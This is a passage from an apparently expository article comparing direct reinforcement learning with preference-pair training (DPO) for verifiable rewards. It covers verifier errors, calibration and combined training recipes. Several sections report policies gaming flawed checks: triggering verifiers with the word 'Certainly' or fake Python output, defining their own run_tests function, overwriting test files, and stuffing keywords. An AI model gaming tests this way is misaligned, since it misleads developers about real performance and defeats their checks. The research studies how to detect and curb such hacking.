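| Wrong answer that the verifier accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong answers | −0.58 each | −0.77 each |

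GRPO now reinforces the false pass as strongly as each of the two correct answers. The preference method pairs each of the three accepted answers with each of the five rejected ones, which gives 15 pairs. Ten are sound, but the other five rank one wrong answer above another. The two pairs that would have ranked a correct answer above the false pass are lost. A trainer who draws one pair at random has a one-in-three chance of rewarding the false pass, which also receives a third of GRPO's upward push.

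A pair that ranks a wrong answer above a correct one requires two errors, a false pass and a false rejection. Suppose the verifier errs at random, accepting a share a of wrong answers and rejecting a share b of correct ones. Given one answer of each kind, it ranks them correctly with probability (1 − a)(1 − b) and backwards with probability ab. The difference is

$$(1-a)(1-b)-ab=1-a-b$$

With both error rates at 10%, the verifier ranks the two answers correctly 81% of the time, ranks them backwards 1% of the time, and ties them otherwise, for a net lead of 80 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors multiply direct RL's signal by the same quantity, 1 − a − b, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If ties count as comparisons with no winner, random errors therefore weaken direct RL's signal and the preference signal equally on average.

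False passes matter most on hard problems. If the policy can't solve a problem at all, every pass is false. When only one of eight answers passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest GRPO can give in a group of eight. Preference pairs don't reduce this effect, because DPO's first update gives such a group even more relative weight than GRPO does.

*G3PO* points out that a weighted sum of correctness and process score could partly compensate for a wrong verdict, which its strict ranking by correctness can't do.

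### When the policy can exploit an error

Direct RL can tolerate many random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that they mostly slow training as long as 1 − a − b stays positive. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without any flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance varies between models.

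Verifier errors are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using deliberately flawed verifiers. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracies at 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

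The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong answers slightly above or below the true value, and accuracy levelled off. When the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the results were worse, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

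False rejections did less harm, even when they were very common. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that exploitation can reinforce itself because the policy generates its own training answers. As false passes make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the next update. The team trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to a rule, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

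Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell which accepted answers are wrong from the record of prompts, answers and verdicts alone, because the record would be the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Preference pairs are built from that record, so they can't supply the missing information. Someone has to check the answers in another way. When the team did this for a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, accuracy reached 95.2%.

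### Exploiting tests during training on code

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a flaw of this kind in a grader for LeetCode problems. The grader ran any function called run_tests in the policy's answer, so the policy could write its own test and pass it. After 80 steps of direct RL, 24.2% of the answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model passed this grader but failed the real tests.

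From that point, the team could run the real tests on only a third of the answers that passed. When they picked groups to check at random, 36% to 52% of answers were hacks late in training. When they started with the groups that had the fewest passes, hacking fell close to zero within about ten steps, because a false pass gets its largest advantage in those groups.

The team gave each hack it caught a lower reward than an ordinary failure, which pushed the policy away from hacking. If the two had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from groups that contained only hacks and ordinary failures. Similarly, deleting a preference pair that favours a hack only stops the push towards it. Pushing the policy away from the hack requires a pair in which the hack is the rejected answer.

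Policies don't exploit every flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems. The false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study they cover, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the test file when they started direct RL without examples of overwriting it.

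### What fixed data prevents

When a trainer collects pairs in advance, the verifier checks only answers written before training began. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers exploit a flaw in the verifier. A stored set of 12,000 answers would contain about 120 exploits throughout training. A direct RL run that draws 256 answers per step would start with two or three exploits in each step. If the policy learned to use the flaw half the time, each step would contain 128 exploits, and the verifier would reward all of them.

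DPO could still learn the exploit from those 120 examples. But the stored pairs can't contain an exploit that the starting model never produced, whereas a policy trained on fresh answers might discover one later and be rewarded for it. Semi-online DPO allows this each time it refreshes the answers, and online DPO allows it at every step. Offline GRPO, REBEL or QRPO could train on the stored rewards without forming preferences, and new exploits couldn't enter their training data either.

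One drawback of this protection is that offline DPO is less accurate in mathematics. Fixed data also preserves random errors. If the verifier wrongly accepts an answer once, training repeats that mistake on every pass through the data, whereas a new sample would probably contain a different mistake.

Even a few hacks in the stored answers can lead to hacking during later RL. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned to imitate stored answers, only 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the models began hacking within the first 100 steps of direct RL, and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the stored answers by the true reward instead of the flawed one removed the inherited hacking. Because these models learned by imitation rather than DPO, the percentages may not apply to preference pairs.

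### DPO can over-optimise without a verifier in the loop

Training on fixed pairs can lower the quality of a policy's outputs even if the policy never exploits the verifier. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries. They tested the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policy moved further from the reference model, quality first rose and then fell. When the constraint on that movement was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO and the larger models were less prone to the decline.

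The paper's explanation is that a policy can satisfy the loss while putting nearly all its probability on an answer nobody has judged, as in the earlier three-answer example.

Developers can't reliably spot the problem from DPO's own metrics. In these experiments, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the policy ranked correctly was a good guide to summary quality. With direct RL, developers can at least see the verifier's score on the policy's latest answers, although that score can mislead when the policy is hacking.

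Later work still treats over-optimisation in DPO as unsolved. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues reweight the stored answers in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) and report that this reduces the decline, especially when the constraint is weak.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, instead train several policies on separate parts of the data. They then use the lowest of the policies' rescaled probabilities for each answer. This favours answers that are likely under every policy, so an answer gains little if one policy overrates it by accident. The method consistently beat DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and also did well at 34 billion. These studies concern preference data in general, so they show a weakness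 of learning from fixed pairs but not how often it would appear with a verifier's labels.

### Inspecting and filtering the pairs

People have time to check a fixed dataset. In Verma and Ravindran's mathematics experiments, about 700 pairs were enough for DPO, so checking every chosen answer with a slower, better verifier would take about 700 checks. Li and colleagues' policy generated 256 answers at each of 40 steps, or 10,240 in total, and a full audit would have needed to check every one that passed.

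Some checks before training can also help direct RL. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that sampled 16 programs per problem to find where incomplete tests would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the expected false passes. The repaired tests would help with either method, but a policy trained on fresh answers could still find another flaw.

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how filtering can work with an unreliable verifier. Its method, VERI-DPO, trains a model to summarise hospital stays. A separate language model checks each claim in a summary against the patient's records and labels it as supported, not supported or not addressed. This verifier is unreliable on single claims; on development data, only about 29% of its high-confidence "not supported"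 flags were right.

The trainer samples eight summaries for each prompt and scores each one. Supported claims raise the score, unsupported claims lower it three times as much, and repetition also lowers it. Two summaries can form a pair only if the chosen one scores at least two points higher and their numbers of checkable claims differ by no more than six. This limit on the difference controls for length, because a summary could otherwise win by saying less. The chosen summary can contain at most two claims that the verifier labels as unsupported, and the rejected one must contain at least one high-confidence flag.

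Of 2,160 prompts, 1,513 yielded a usable pair. The verifier found an average of 0.5 unsupported claims in the chosen summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones. Selection could account for much of this gap, because the trainer picks each pair from eight candidates. If each summary had 18 claims and the verifier flagged 10% of them at random, the most and least flagged of eight summaries would still differ by about 3.5 flags on average.

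Other judges confirmed that training on the pairs improved the summaries, although by less than the verifier's scores suggested. On new patients, the share of unsupported claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the verifier that had selected the pairs, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The verifier and GPT-4o saw different evidence, which may explain some of the difference. The rest may come from the policy learning what this verifier tends to accept. Two researchers who compared summaries without knowing their source preferred VERI-DPO's for accuracy in 56 of 100 assessments and the original model's in 18.

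The gain was much smaller on a second collection of 1,000 patients. There, GPT-4o's estimate of unsupported claims fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

The team also trained models on pairs chosen in different ways, with three runs each:

| Pairs used for DPO | Unsupported claims, training verifier | Unsupported claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
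| Random pairs | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| Clear gap, without controls on coverage and repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| Clear gap, with both controls | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 | 0.018 |

Without the controls, the chosen summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, and the trained model repeated itself about five times as much. The training verifier barely detected the damage. Its estimate of unsupported claims rose by only 0.2 points, while GPT-4o's rose by 1.2 points.

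The experiment had no direct RL run, so it doesn't show that filtered pairs beat direct RL, which could use the same score, including its penalties for repetition and missing content. With a simple pass/fail verifier, requiring a clear score gap wouldn't help, because every pair has a gap of exactly 1. A developer would need a second source of information, such as additional tests, to decide which pairs to trust.

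### Adding a second opinion

Pyatkin and colleagues found a different kind of hacking, in which the checks were accurate but covered only part of the task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with GRPO to satisfy constraints on its answers. One prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximise profit, and also required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model ignored the question about the flower shop and kept repeating the keywords in bold.

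The team measured the drop in general quality with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges ordinary chat answers. They then tried adding a reward model trained on preferences between whole answers. An answer that met at least one constraint gained a point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point if it didn't.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval, practised constraints | IFBench, new constraints |
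|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| GRPO on constraints alone | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| GRPO on constraints and reward model | 31.6 | 86.1 | 30.0 |

The reward model restored most of the lost quality, but the improvement on new constraints shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The run with the reward model also used eight answers per prompt instead of 16, and it may have differed in length and batch size, so the reward model might not account for the whole change.

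The flower shop prompt shows why the extra score helps. Suppose each constraint is worth one point. A list of keywords that meets all four constraints scores 4, and a proper solution that falls short of 972 words scores 3. With the reward model's adjustment, the list would drop to 3.5 and the solution would rise to 4. The order changes because the reward model adds information about the answer's quality. A preference pair built from the original checks alone would still have the list as the chosen answer and the solution as the rejected one.

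Pyatkin and colleagues' DPO experiment used the same kind of checks, but they didn't report AlpacaEval scores for the DPO models. Those models may have kept more of their general quality, because their chosen answers came from five general-purpose models that probably wrote few keyword lists. If so, the source of the answers would explain the benefit, and training a model to imitate the same chosen answers might have preserved quality too.

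## Which route leaves a model better calibrated?

When a model has to state a probability, direct RL calibrates it better than preference pairs do, as long as the reward is a suitable scoring rule and the trainer doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Turning the scores into preferences discards the size of the penalty for a confident mistake, which discourages the model from overstating its confidence. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, neither route teaches a model how confident to be. In the one comparison of DPO and GRPO on the same checkable tasks, both left the model overconfident.

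### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins, often ten, and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and actual frequency. A model that always claims 99% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.39.

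Good calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event's true chance is q, the average score is

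$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. Only the honest probability therefore gets the best average score, which makes the Brier score "strictly proper". The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is also strictly proper. A program can compute either score once the outcome is known, so both can serve as verifiable rewards. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), for example, trains a forecasting agent on one minus the Brier score.

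### Forecasts as preference pairs

In a hypothetical example of what goes wrong with preference pairs, an event has a 70% chance of happening and the policy writes two forecasts, 0.7 and 1.0.

| Outcome | Chance | Brier score of 0.7 | Brier score of 1.0 | Better forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
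| Average | | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model can forecast either 0.7 or 1.0. The honest forecast, 0.7, has the lower average loss. But if a trainer forms each preference pair after the outcome is known, 1.0 is the chosen answer 70% of the time, so preference training favours the overconfident forecast.

The effect can be very strong. Suppose the policy is trained on many such questions, can't distinguish them, and starts out equally likely to answer 0.7 or 1.0. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy is (7/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4,800, times as likely to answer 1.0 as 0.7. Direct RL on the Brier score, with a KL penalty of the same strength, would instead make 0.7 about 2.5 times as likely as 1.0.

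Weighting each pair by its gap makes training favour 0.7, the correct forecast. The forecast of 1.0 then gets an average weight of 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063, and the forecast of 0.7 gets 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153. REBEL, which fits reward differences with a squared loss, would also favour 0.7, because that forecast's reward is 0.09 higher on average. The error therefore comes from discarding the gap, not from comparing two answers.

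GRPO can have the same problem. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, regardless of the gap between the two rewards. The forecast of 1.0 then gets an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Without the division, its advantage is +0.045 when the event happens and −0.255 when it doesn't, an average of −0.045. A larger group doesn't help if it contains only these two forecasts, because the divided advantages still don't depend on the size of the reward gap.

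### Overconfidence from GRPO's normalisation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this form of GRPO against three other direct RL methods: GRPO without the division, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

The first experiment used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each category with its own random rate of "yes" answers. A minimal policy picked a probability from 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect the activity of other genes in a cell. The outcomes came from a real laboratory screen.

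| Method | ECE, made-up questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differed, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%. On the made-up questions, standard GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a true rate below it. Clipping the probability ratio did not affect calibration.

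The gene experiment may overstate how badly GRPO does in practice. Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO after the same number of steps as the other methods, to see what it converges to, even though its validation reward began falling early. A developer watching that reward would have stopped training sooner.

This happens because the same outcome determines every score in the group. If most forecasts are above 50%, their scores are close together when the event happens and further apart when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores therefore shrinks the penalty for a confident forecast that was wrong more than the reward for one that was right.

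Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that this update effectively aims for when groups are large. For a yes-or-no event with true chance q and forecasts clustered around p, their formula reduces to

$$\text{target odds}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the true chance is 70% and the policy already forecasts about 70%, the target is 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, and it keeps moving towards certainty. The target rises when q is above one half and falls when it is below, which matches the results on the made-up questions. The ratio is the same for the Brier and logarithmic scores.

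With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues tested the effect on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched news archives before forecasting. They trained it with and without the division, first using the Brier score as the reward and then the logarithmic score. In these runs, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores under either reward, but it did not significantly change how often the outcome forecast as most likely was correct.

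### Two studies of real forecasts

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained forecasters with DPO. They took yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and had two 14-billion-parameter models write two different forecasts for each question. The forecast closer to the outcome became the chosen answer, so if the event didn't happen, a forecast of 4% was chosen over one of 8%. This produced 9,427 pairs.

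Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 on 2,300 later questions, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's score improved from 0.212 to 0.197. Control models trained on pairs with random labels scored 0.214 and 0.212, respectively, so most of the gain came from training on the outcomes rather than from further exposure to the news in the prompts.

The study suggests that squared error reduces overconfidence because it penalises large misses more heavily. The heavier penalty can't have helped during training, however, because DPO uses only the order of the two forecasts, and squared error ranks them in the same order as distance from the outcome does.

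Turtel and colleagues didn't measure calibration, but their models' forecasts became more extreme. The share of the DeepSeek model's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05, meaning within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, rose from 23.2% to 32.8%. The share scoring above 0.5, or at least 71 points off, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way. We would expect more extreme forecasts from the 70% example, but a model that had learned to read the news better would also make them. If the starting models' forecasts were too close to 50%, making them more extreme could even have improved calibration.

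Three months later, an overlapping team compared DPO with direct RL. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, started every method from the same DeepSeek model and trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions. The direct RL methods used the negative Brier score as the reward. One of them was ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The first version of the paper gives these results on about 3,300 test questions:

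| Training method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.214 |
| GRPO | 0.210 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.206 |
| DPO | 0.205 |
| ReMax | 0.197 |

ReMax also had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.051. DPO's ECE was at least 0.035 higher. But DPO was more accurate than standard GRPO and as accurate as GRPO without the division, so the choice of direct RL method affected accuracy as much as the choice between direct RL and preference pairs.

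The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs, because DPO trained on a fixed set of forecasts four times, whereas the direct RL methods used each question once and scored new forecasts. Turtel and colleagues warn that repeated passes cause severe overfitting in their direct RL runs, because the model starts to learn the outcomes. The same could have happened to DPO and made it overconfident.

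The first study's DPO model and the second study's ReMax model both had a Brier score of 0.197, but these scores aren't comparable either, because the studies used different test questions. The timing of the news also differed. The DPO study used news from 14 days before each question resolved, while the ReMax study used news from before a random date when the question was open. The choice of test set can greatly affect measured calibration. When a revision of the second study tested ReMax on 1,265 questions with stricter checks for leaked information, its Brier score was almost unchanged at 0.199, but its ECE was 0.067.

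The second study also shows the effect of GRPO's division on real questions. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including many of exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. But the model trained without the division sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, and the team had to add penalties for this when it trained on a larger set of questions.

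Later work by some of the same researchers, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, again uses proper scores directly as rewards.

### Tasks with one right answer

For mathematics or factual questions, the usual pass/fail reward ignores confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer is scored the same whether the model claims to be 95% or 50% sure. Preference pairs built from these rewards also ignore confidence, since the correct answer is chosen however sure the model claims to be.

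Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence s after its answer and add a Brier term to the reward. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(s-c)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If an answer has probability q of being correct, stating q as the confidence earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability of being correct.

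The reward needs both its correctness term and its Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a policy could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score could also favor wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported at 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer reported at zero confidence would score 0.

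Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified form of GRPO, once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA, so the model often lacked the evidence to be sure of its answer.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
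| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Training on correctness alone also lowered the ECE on the tasks used in training, but probably only because the model was right more often. On HotpotQA, its accuracy of 63% and its ECE of 0.37 add up to 1, as they would if its stated confidence were always 100%. On other tasks, where accuracy hardly improved, its calibration got worse.

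Asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. On HotpotQA, reflection lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model trained on correctness alone only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term in its reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the reflection.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation should do less harm here than in forecasting. A group often contains both right and wrong answers, and the trainer divides all their advantages by the same number, so confident right answers don't gain weight relative to confident wrong ones.

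Converting this reward to pairs would bring back the earlier problem. Suppose two answers each have an independent 70% chance of being right, and the policy gives one a confidence of 0.7 and the other 1.0. The calibrated answer gets an average reward of 0.49 and the overconfident one 0.40. But the overconfident answer scores higher whenever it is right, so it would be the chosen answer in 70% of pairs.

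*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the combined reward pushed stated confidence towards extreme values and made gradient sizes fluctuate. Instead of changing the reward, a developer can train a second model to predict whether an answer is right, which would also work after DPO. Damani and colleagues tried this after direct RL on correctness. It nearly matched the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, equalled it on mathematics, and did somewhat worse on other tasks. It also requires running two models.

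### DPO and GRPO on the same tasks

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks by imitation, GRPO and DPO. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics. They measured confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of asking the model to state a number. For multiple choice, they used the probability of the selected label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". Training also included these self-evaluation questions.

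The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
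| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), and DPO's was lower than GRPO's on all seven tasks, although the paper's abstract concludes that both methods made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence. That could account for most of GRPO's improvement, since its ECE fell by 0.028 and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. It explains a smaller share of DPO's improvement, since its ECE fell by 0.046 and its accuracy rose by 3.1 points.

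DPO's lower AUROC comes almost entirely from grade-school mathematics, where it scored 0.629 and GRPO scored 0.799. Both models got about 94% of those problems right, so these scores depend on the confidence they gave to a small number of wrong answers. Over the other six tasks, both methods average 0.811. In this experiment, then, DPO was slightly better calibrated and not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment covers only one model, and GRPO samples new answers as it trains, so the two runs may also have differed in how fresh their training answers were.

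Direct reinforcement learning and DPO can both make output probabilities too extreme. Suppose the evidence in a question makes one of two labels right 70% of the time. Imitation trains a model to give that label a probability of 70%. Under a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty, the policy earns the most on average by always picking the likelier label, so that label's probability goes to 100%. If the reference model gave both labels equal odds, DPO would take the probability to 99.98% with β = 0.1 but leave it at 70% with β = 1. DPO's calibration on such questions therefore depends heavily on a setting that developers rarely choose for that purpose.

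GRPO, like DPO, pushes right and wrong answers apart, but this doesn't necessarily improve the model's confidence estimates. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proves that GRPO's update improves only a linear stand-in for a measure like the AUROC, which doesn't guarantee that more pairs of right and wrong answers end up in the right order. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose during GRPO training while confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. DPO's logistic loss puts more weight on pairs that are still in the wrong order, but the results for Qwen3-4B show no benefit from this.

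Models trained by imitation were better calibrated than those trained by either method. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that imitation cut the ECE to about 7% on one task and 4% on another, while GRPO was about 3% more accurate but left most confidence values near 1. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning when Xie and colleagues trained it, so a short imitation stage can apparently repair calibration afterwards. However, they tested the model only on the seven tasks it had practised, and in experiments by Damani and colleagues, overconfidence was worst on tasks outside the training data.

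## Why do many training recipes use both?

The best-documented recipes that use both methods train on preference pairs first, then use direct RL on the verifier's results. The pairs carry different information from those results, usually the difference between a strong model's answers and a weak one's. The success of these recipes is therefore little evidence for converting a verifier's scores into pairs.

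### Where the pairs come from

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern of training a model first to imitate good answers, then on preference pairs with DPO, and finally by direct RL. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pairs were made. Strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. Some pairs compared the model's own answers with those of other models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept direct RL as the last stage.

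*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) dropped the judge for the reasoning version of the next model, OLMo 3. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model from the same family, wrote every rejected one. The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but didn't check whether they were right, so both answers to a hard mathematics problem could be wrong. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reused 150,000 of these pairs for a model trained on AMD chips.

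So in all three recipes, a judge's score or the size of a model decided which answer was better, and a verifier did not.

### What each stage added

| Model | Test | After imitation | After DPO | After direct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| | AlpacaEval | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
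| | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| Instella-MoE | AIME 2025 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| | IFEval | 81.5 | 77.1 | 83.7 |
| | AlpacaEval | 40.9 | 46.8 | 45.8 |

DPO most consistently improved chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval. In Tülu 3, DPO raised the average of ten tests by 2.1 points, and AlpacaEval alone accounted for 1.9 of those points. In OLMo 3, training on preference pairs also improved performance in competition mathematics and code.

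Direct RL helped most with answers that a program can check, but part of its gain came from recovering points lost during DPO. Tülu 3's MATH score fell by 3.5 points during DPO, then rose by 7.4 during direct RL. Instella-MoE's final IFEval score was 6.6 points above the DPO model's but only 2.2 above the score after imitation.

Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks (experts), needed extra steps in both stages. DPO at first made the model less accurate. A mechanism that spreads work evenly among the experts was still running, and it changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism off, the top-ranked expert changed for 5% of tokens, and DPO helped.

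Liu and colleagues then ran direct RL only on instructions with checkable constraints. IFEval rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but AIME 2025 fell from 73.2 to 65.2. To fix this, they returned to the DPO model and trained it on its own answers, with two frozen models as teachers. The RL model scored the answers to instruction-following prompts, and a copy of the DPO model scored the rest. This kept most of the IFEval gain and restored mathematics performance. They report no run of direct RL without DPO, so the effect of the preference stage on the final model is unknown.

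### Learning from the gap between two models

OLMo 3's preference pairs are based on what Geng and colleagues call delta learning. A model can learn from a pair even when the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse in a relevant way. Imitation trains the model towards the chosen answer, including its faults. DPO's update follows the difference between the two answers' score vectors, so faults that both answers share tend to cancel.

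They first tested this on a trivial quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but the pairs set no limit on how far the number should rise or fall.

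The effect on general ability was much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9 on eight tests. Training it to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In a larger experiment, the researchers replaced Tülu 3's preference pairs with pairs that favored a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 tests. They also proved, for logistic regression, that learning from the difference between two misleading teachers can still improve a better student.

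Ettinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with imitation on an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model:

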